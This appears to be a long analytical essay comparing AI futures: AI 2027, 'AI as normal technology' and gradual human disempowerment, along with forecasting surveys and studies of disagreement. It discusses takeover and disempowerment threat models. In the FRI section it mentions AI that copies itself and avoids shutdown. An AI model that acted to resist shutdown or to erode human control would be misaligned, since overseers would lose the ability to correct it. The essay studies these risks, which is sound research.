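Under all three accounts, a policy ranks higher if it leaves people able to bring about more long-run futures that differ in ways they care about, and to change course later. Choices open only to a handful of executives or officials count for little. An analyst who treated humanity as a single agent would count those choices in full and might rank some policies differently.

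### Research that speeds itself up

The main state variables in *AI 2027* are the ability of the best AI systems, the speed of AI research, the leading company's advantage over its rivals, and how well the systems' goals match what their developers intended. The causal link is a loop in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains systems that are good at AI research, then uses them to build better ones.

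Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the effect with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of research, and its successor triples it. Only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest comes from more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing as before, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress about 25% faster.

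During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at every task. The authors consider this speed roughly their median guess, but find it plausible that the change could happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for it to start, but their median estimates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they accepted a less probable story so that people would have specific hypotheses to examine.

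Faster research doesn't guarantee that the loop accelerates, because discoveries also get harder. In a simple invented model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research f times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much work. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of

d/f.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and d is 1.5. If f is 2, the next two doublings take 9 months and 6.75 months. If f is 1.2, they take 15 months and 18.75 months. The story in *AI 2027* requires f to stay above d until AI has passed human ability. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the acceleration would eventually end. In its example, the cost of training a certain model halves every year until AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research reaches its limits.

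Narayanan and Kapoor object that the outside world limits the speed of the loop. AI systems have to learn consequential work partly by doing it, and safety restricts how fast they can practice. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, answers this objection. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars have therefore probably taken so long because current AI needs so much data, which could improve. This shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take decades of practice, but not that AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager, who already has some sixteen years of experience of the physical world.

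The project's better reply is that AI companies can automate their own research first. They are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and free to adopt a new model immediately. Even there, the tasks AI can't do will limit the speedup. If AI does 70% of the work instantly and the other 30% takes as long as before, research becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. For research to go 100 times faster, AI would have to remove 99% of the time it takes. The disagreement is therefore largely about the last few tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run and waiting for their results.

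### Slow spread through institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor track several state variables separately: how capable AI methods are, which products use them, how much people use those products, and how far organizations and laws have adapted. In their account, benefits and harms come mainly from use, so a sudden jump in capability need not cause a sudden change in society. They usually compare AI to electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers.

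Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied on a consequence of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Hospitals that discover such mistakes have good reason to be cautious about the next tool.

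The claim that people keep control depends on a different link. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they deny that this must give AI systems power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This definition is close to what empowerment measures. People can withhold power by auditing systems, restricting their access and making their actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of this kind of control, mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

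Their evidence is mixed. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that market forces probably didn't make social media companies careful, since it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. People may therefore keep control where failures are easy to trace, but lose some where they aren't.

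The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors, for example, started using chatbots without waiting for hospitals to approve a sepsis tool. In one study the project cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. People can adopt a general chatbot without their institution's help because it needs no installation and little training.

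Narayanan and Kapoor count hours instead of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours can mislead too, because an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Neither statistic quite measures retained choice. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, but is counted as a user just like a doctor who does whatever the chatbot recommends.

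Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their model because it has its own dynamics and much of it is secret. The AI Futures Project, however, considers armed forces one of the three most important groups of adopters, along with AI companies and governments. If competition between armies pushes them to give AI more power, the institutions that slow its spread elsewhere might not restrain them.

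### Influence that erodes without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues look at how much of the work and thinking in the economy, culture and the state comes from people, and how well each system serves what people want. In their account, these systems serve people mainly because they need them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending is around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

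If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies then has little reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their people. This process doesn't require hostile AI or a sudden jump in capabilities. The account has no timetable because the speed of the process depends on how quickly competition pushes people out.

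In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms and crime may fall, but they no longer decide what the economy or the government does. Retained choice would fall, even though measured welfare might rise.

Remedies can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

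A claim that the loss is permanent needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. The ability to restore influence is therefore a separate state variable, as in the example of quick and gradual deployment.

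Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out how people push back when they interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. The history of nuclear power, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention for another purpose, fits his objection, because a backlash in many countries severely limited its use.

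Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Later, a state with advanced AI might be able to predict protests and stop them before they have any effect.

This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would. People have the most leverage early on, while the economy still runs on their work, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. By the time it is obvious, they have less to bargain with. The outcome depends on whether enough people recognize the danger in time to act. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think intervention is possible now.

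Not all of Jedlička's additions make the future more open. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. A mass movement might preserve people's influence, but a violent conflict could destroy options that gradual change would have left open.

### Three policies under each account

Under a policy of wide release, developers give everyone access to their best models and publish the weights, the trained numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Under concentration, governments allow only a few supervised organizations to work on the most capable systems. Under a slowdown, the leading developers hold back for a year or two.

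The following table separates what the authors of each account have written, there or in later work, from what one has to infer.

| Account | Policy | Effect on retained choice | What the authors say | What one has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating research | Wide release | Narrows it | A rival that stole Agent-1 could speed up its research by nearly 50% | Publishing the weights would help every rival at once, for good |
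| Self-accelerating research | Concentration | Mixed | Secret development is dangerous, and so is power in a few hands | Fewer developers are easier to watch, but may keep the power for themselves |
| Self-accelerating research | Slowdown | Widens it, if rivals also slow down | Governments should delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | A year or two would give some of the same benefit |
| Slow spread | Wide release | Widens it | Open models promote competition and help defenders | More people can adapt AI to their own purposes |
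| Slow spread | Concentration | Narrows it | It creates single points of failure and concentrates power | Everyone else's options would depend on a few suppliers |
| Slow spread | Slowdown | Changes it little | Drastic restrictions would do harm, though brief ones may help defenders prepare | Two years matter little over several decades |
| Eroding influence | Wide release | Probably narrows it | Competition pushes firms and states to replace people | Cheap, unrestricted models add to the pressure |
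| Eroding influence | Concentration | Probably narrows it | States that live on AI profits can ignore their citizens | Supervisors would gain the same independence from the public |
| Eroding influence | Slowdown | Widens it slightly | Limits on AI's influence are mostly stopgaps | The time helps only if people use it to strengthen institutions |

If AI research accelerates itself, a slowdown ranks first, concentration second and wide release last. If AI spreads slowly, wide release ranks first, a slowdown second and concentration last. Switching accounts therefore reverses the order of wide release and concentration. Narayanan and Kapoor write that fostering open models would help govern a normal technology but might let a superintelligence escape control, and that limiting who can build powerful AI might contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks of a normal technology. They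 doubt that a compromise between the two policies would work.

If influence erodes, a slowdown still ranks first, but the order of wide release and concentration is unclear. Neither makes people necessary again. Wide release could spread ownership of AI and give people systems that represent their interests, which Kulveit and colleagues list among possible remedies. Concentration could weaken the competition that leads companies to replace people, but not the competition between states.

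The advantage of a slowdown under the first account depends heavily on who takes part. In *AI 2027*, rival companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, with the leading Chinese company about six months behind. If OpenBrain paused alone for a year, it would fall behind all of them. But a joint one-year pause could be valuable if it came midway through the systems' progress from research engineers to superhuman. That progress takes only about a year in the story, so the pause would double the time available for finding out whether the systems are safe.

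The same team, the AI Futures Project, now recommends a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence by a decade. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time on safety without fear that the other is racing ahead.

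Plan A also shows that the policies interact, which a table with one row per policy can't show. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo presents the plan partly as a way to avoid concentrating power. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another summary of the interview, the plan combines the slowdown with openness about research and a broad spread of AI. Wide access can therefore be harmful during a race but useful under an agreement, if sharing leaves nobody with a secret lead worth protecting.

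Under slow spread, the table's verdict on a slowdown is mild because a two-year delay is only 5% of the transition if AI takes 40 years to transform the economy, as electricity did. How the slowdown is enforced could matter more than the delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. To keep capable models out of circulation, a government would need to license developers, restrict open weights, and tighten the rules as the techniques spread. If those powers outlasted the slowdown, its effect would be closer to that of concentration.

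### What the authors of the first two accounts agree on

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthor Thomas Larsen published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, several of which depend on the idea of "strong AGI". They define this as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

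Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, though the *AI 2027* side thinks it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. They also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about one state variable: when, if ever, strong AGI arrives. The statement gives median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for the three authors on the *AI 2027* side.

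Following the verdicts for slow spread until strong AGI is near works only for policies whose effects end before it arrives. Other policies can suit the world before strong AGI and still leave people badly placed afterwards, because published weights stay in circulation and a habit of relying on a few suppliers may be hard to break.

The agreement preserves part of the verdict on wide release. Both sides think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, because people benefit and learn about the risks. But the verdict on open weights remains split, since a company can sell access to a model without publishing its weights, and none of the eleven points is an endorsement of publishing them.

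Both sides consider rapid AI improvement in secret dangerous, although *AI 2027* expects AI that automates its own research to improve explosively, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks to hold it back. Both also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which would make any concentrated project easier to supervise. Their joint statement doesn't settle whether governments should limit the number of projects, and it recommends no slowdown.

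Kulveit and colleagues were not part of this agreement, and their account gives reasons to question it. If competition drives people out of the economy, it does so through the spread of AI products. They could more easily accept the statement's rule that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems, since they also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they warn that companies would have strong incentives to get around such a requirement, and that these incentives grow with the value of what companies give up by complying.

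### Evidence on the disputed links

High benchmark scores are only weak evidence for one of the first two accounts over the other. In the joint statement, both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark that leading companies were citing when the statement was written. They disagree about what such scores mean for real work. As with Herrington's comparison of the World3 scenarios, a result that both models allowed for barely changes their relative odds.

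Evidence about research speed would be more useful, but the available figures often measure something else. The AI Futures Project cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code in 2025. If writing code takes up a fifth of a researcher's time, having AI do 30% of it instantly would speed up research by only about 6%. Having AI do all of it instantly would speed up research by 25%, half the 50% that *AI 2027* assumed for early 2026. A large share of AI-written code is therefore only weak evidence for self-accelerating research.

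A measured multiplier of 1.5 or more, including time spent on experiments, would be stronger evidence, but it would not show that the loop sustains itself. That would require evidence that successive improvements were arriving faster even as they got harder to find. A company could triple the speed of its research once and then slow down again. Such a result would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automation in AI research will increase gradually.

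The AI Futures Project has compared parts of *AI 2027* with real events. In the story, the American military begins to expand its contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026. The project noted that the Defense Department had already signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025. This favors the team's view of how quickly governments adopt AI, but only slightly, since a government can sign a contract without handing over important decisions.

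The team's forecasts moved the other way in 2025. When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, these had shifted later by two, four and two years, because of events and because the team had improved its forecasting model. This favors a slower version of the first account more than it favors slow spread, because all three medians still fell within ten years. The team hasn't abandoned early dates, and *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing.

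The economy looked fairly normal when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that economic growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures fit a slow spread of AI well. They are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which also predicted that people would find other tasks until strong AGI arrived. National totals can also hide losses in particular groups, such as young people looking for their first job.

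The same figures are modest evidence against the idea that people are already losing their place in the economy. They can't rule out a later loss, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth could hide one. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of national income that goes to AI instead of to workers or owners of capital. If people's share of decisions fell while employment stayed high, that would favor their account over the one in which AI spreads slowly.

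Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. This supports their claim that restrictions delay access only briefly. It also casts doubt on whether concentration is possible, which weakens the case for it under every account. But it doesn't show that wide release is safe. They emphasize that an attacker, unlike a company, doesn't have to reorganize before using a new model, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse.

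Political responses so far give some support to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that noticing a problem isn't enough. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in the same essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States, even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support. They blame a government with too many veto points, not the influence of AI companies. The delay fits the prediction that people will struggle to coordinate, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues propose. Jedlička can also reply that organized resistance usually follows visible harm, and that most of the harm in these accounts hasn't happened yet.

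## What forecasters and AI systems disagree about

*AI 2027* and its rivals contain detailed reasoning but few probabilities for how the transition ends. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has asked people on both sides of the debate for these probabilities and tried to find out why their answers differ so much.

### Eight weeks of argument

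In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to work on their disagreement for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were skeptics who had earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were domain experts whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. FRI found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI picked the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

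The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median skeptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

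Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments. This much stubbornness isn't unusual, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic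 and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

The table gives group medians for five of the questions. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned; skeptics) | Concerned group's risk with and without it | Skeptics' risk with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.10% |
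| Major powers go to war | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 18.9% | 0.20%; 0.12% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.10%; 0.10% |
| AI heavily influences a democratic election | 2%; 0.3% | 20%; 20.9% | 1%; 0.10% |
| A six-month pause | 5%; 3% | 9%; 21.8% | 0.09%; 0.10% |

Evidence that would greatly change one group's risk estimate would often barely change the other's. If respected alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, while the skeptics' estimate would stay the same.

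Arithmetic limits how far the skeptics can expect to move. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C),

where U is the catastrophe and C is the crux. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. They may still turn out to be badly wrong, but no question about the next few years can look very important to them in advance.

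Rosenberg and colleagues also mention that people may picture different events when asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down. Someone who already expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture one that meets the question's wording on a technicality. The two would then update differently on the same news.

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become, which people usually argue over. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Much of this 405-year gap must come from different views about what happens after AI becomes capable.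 Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about this too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that participants who were concerned about AI risk gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments, one reader suggested that their position requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

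### The 2026 panel and its record

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel roughly once a month. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy when it launched (FRI, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters'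 was 2047.

Because the forecast is conditional, a person with exactly the median expert's answers would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. They would think it becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

The same survey asked forecasters to predict a METR measure of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that forecasters expected over more than eight months had happened in under three weeks, though one jump on one benchmark can't show that their longer-range forecasts are too slow.

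The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from a tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 people. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. This gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

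Superforecasters and experts both appear to have been too cautious about AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. These averages leave out predicted advances that didn't happen, so a forecaster who expected every advance would look the most accurate.

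The wording of a survey can also change what its numbers mean. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of their fellow panelists to call it rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) criticized the question, and FRI then revised its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

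### Dates, causal links and losses

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AI systems to run most large companies by 2040. Ana thinks voters and shareholders could take control back, and Ben thinks they couldn't, so they disagree about a causal link. If Ana instead expected the change in 2060, they would disagree about a date. They might also agree on both points but disagree about whether the change would be a loss, because Ben cares who makes the decisions and Ana cares only whether people are prosperous. In that case, they have the same world model but want to measure different things.

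Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to count such differences across a whole debate. The current version of their study covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast up to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects and the premises behind each. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments.

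The models compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as genuine contradictions. They also looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the two people settled all their others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
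| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Both are part of an analyst's world model or follow from it, whereas value judgments help determine which losses the analyst counts. Koçak and colleagues count claims about what AI systems will eventually be able to do as forecasts, along with predicted dates.

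One example compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a population of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable. Models A and B in the example of quick and gradual deployment also differ on the second question.

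Other debates have a different mix of disagreements. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots of disagreement, largely because people disagree about whether new work will replace the work machines take over, as it has before. On AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of the divergences. A psychologist might find that companions reduce loneliness, and a critic might accept that finding but deny that a machine can provide the kind of connection that matters.

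These percentages call for some caution. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent, and guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Value judgments were the most likely to go unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but extracting an argument is easier than identifying exactly where two arguments diverge.

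Even a small share of the sources of disagreement can greatly affect a judgment about a civilization's empowerment. One example is whether to count choices open only to a few officials.

FRI's main question defined loss narrowly, as an existential catastrophe. This meant extinction or a permanent collapse, defined as at least a million years with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population under a million. A comfortable world in which billions of people no longer influence their institutions wouldn't count. When FRI asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. That gap is narrower than on the main question, but the questions differ in both definition and time horizon, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

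### What a date leaves out

A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of happening. It averages over everything that governments and companies might do before then, so it doesn't show how any particular action would change the outcome, and many different world models can produce the same date. Two people might both expect AGI in 2050 but disagree about whether to sign a treaty, because one thinks it could delay AGI safely and the other thinks it would drive the research into secret laboratories.

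The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 2% chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast bears more directly on how much choice people retain.

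AI might advance slowly because the research is hard, because investors lose interest or because governments agree to hold it back, and people might be safer in some of these cases than in others. The fivefold difference in risk is therefore not an estimate of how much a deliberate slowdown would help.

The same problem affects the six-month pause in the earlier table. The concerned group estimates the risk at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one, but Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading this gap as strong evidence that a pause would help. Most participants seem to have considered everything a pause would reveal about the world, not only what it would cause. A world that manages to pause may already be more careful in other ways.

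Conditional forecasts can even mislead about whether a policy raises or lowers risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or mild, governments regulate it in 80% of alarming worlds and 20% of mild ones, and regulation halves the risk in both.

| | Alarming world | Mild world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without regulation | 40% | 4% |
| Risk with regulation | 20% | 2% |

If someone learns only that governments have regulated AI, the world is probably alarming, and the risk is

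0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%.

If governments regulated AI whatever kind of world they were in, the risk would be 11%, compared with 22% if they never did. Salge and colleagues require these probabilities under intervention for empowerment. The conditional forecasts make regulation appear to increase the risk, which is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or 11.2%, given that governments haven't regulated AI. An analyst who used those forecasts would therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order.

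An explicit forecasting model helps somewhat, because readers can change its inputs. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project that uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective computing power an "automated coder" would require. An automated coder is a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Readers could use such a model to estimate how a limit on computing power would change when automated coders arrive, but they would need another model to estimate what people could still do after that.

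A single probability also hides how much of it comes from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and thinks that a range like this often suits AI risk better than one number, because people know so little about how AI will develop.

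### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too. FRI tests them on real events with a benchmark called ForecastBench and grades them with the Brier score,

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. After an adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101.

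The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expects AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expects it to take one or two. A reader objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so the comparison favors people.

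The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI systems with its top professional forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) brings together 11 of Metaculus's analyses. The professionals won all four quarterly tournaments by a large margin. As of May 2026, they still beat individual AI systems on a continuing leaderboard, though the systems were improving.

More dramatic claims come from people who sell or trade on AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one company's founder claimed his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The post's author believes him. Even if the story is accurate, a trader can profit by reacting quickly or finding neglected markets, without better judgment about the long term. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also has a commercial interest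 in the question. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that an FRI summary made superforecasters sound more confident about AI overtaking them than they were.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is more useful to anyone interested in world models. It publishes forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting systems, along with the AI systems' reasons for theirs. Readers can see which causal links these forecasts appear to rest on, although a plausible explanation may not be what produced the number. The organizers caution that the forecasts differ in their dates and coverage.

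None of these records tests forecasts of what different policies would do. A government might ask what would happen under wide release, concentration and a slowdown, but it can follow only one of these policies at a time, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other two. A system might predict elections and prices very well while its answers about untried policies are little better than guesses.

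Those answers can also depend on wording. People can reasonably read FRI's phrase "conditional on this question resolving positively" in two ways, and a language model's answer might reflect either. In the invented example above, the answer would be 16.4% under one reading and 11% under the other. Koçak and colleagues ran a model at its most predictable setting when comparing arguments. This makes repeated answers to the same prompt more consistent but doesn't test whether a different wording would change them.

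A sensible check would be to ask several models to estimate the risk overall, with a policy, and without it. The questions would vary in wording, and each would state whether to treat the policy as a choice or as news that it was adopted. If a model gives a 10% risk with the policy and 20% without it, its overall estimate has to lie between the two. An overall estimate of 30% would show that at least one answer is wrong, even though we don't know the policy's real effect.

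### Ten systems can count as two

Agreement between several AI systems is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a person starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. If the systems' errors are independent and all three answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the systems are effectively copies of one another, the odds are only 4 to 1.

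Most cases will fall somewhere in between. If the systems share an answer on half of all questions and err independently on the rest, the odds that three matching answers are correct are about 6 to 1. Assuming independence on every question would overstate those odds tenfold.

Averaging numerical forecasts has the same limit. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as

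n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With r at 0.5, ten systems are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of systems is worth more than two. A crowd of people does better when its members make more varied mistakes. Tests that score each system separately can't measure r, because two systems with identical scores may fail on the same questions or on completely different ones.

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, often with similar methods, so the models are likely to share errors. If the training data contain many discussions of a particular date for AGI, models from different companies may all repeat it, and their agreement would add little independent evidence that the date is right.

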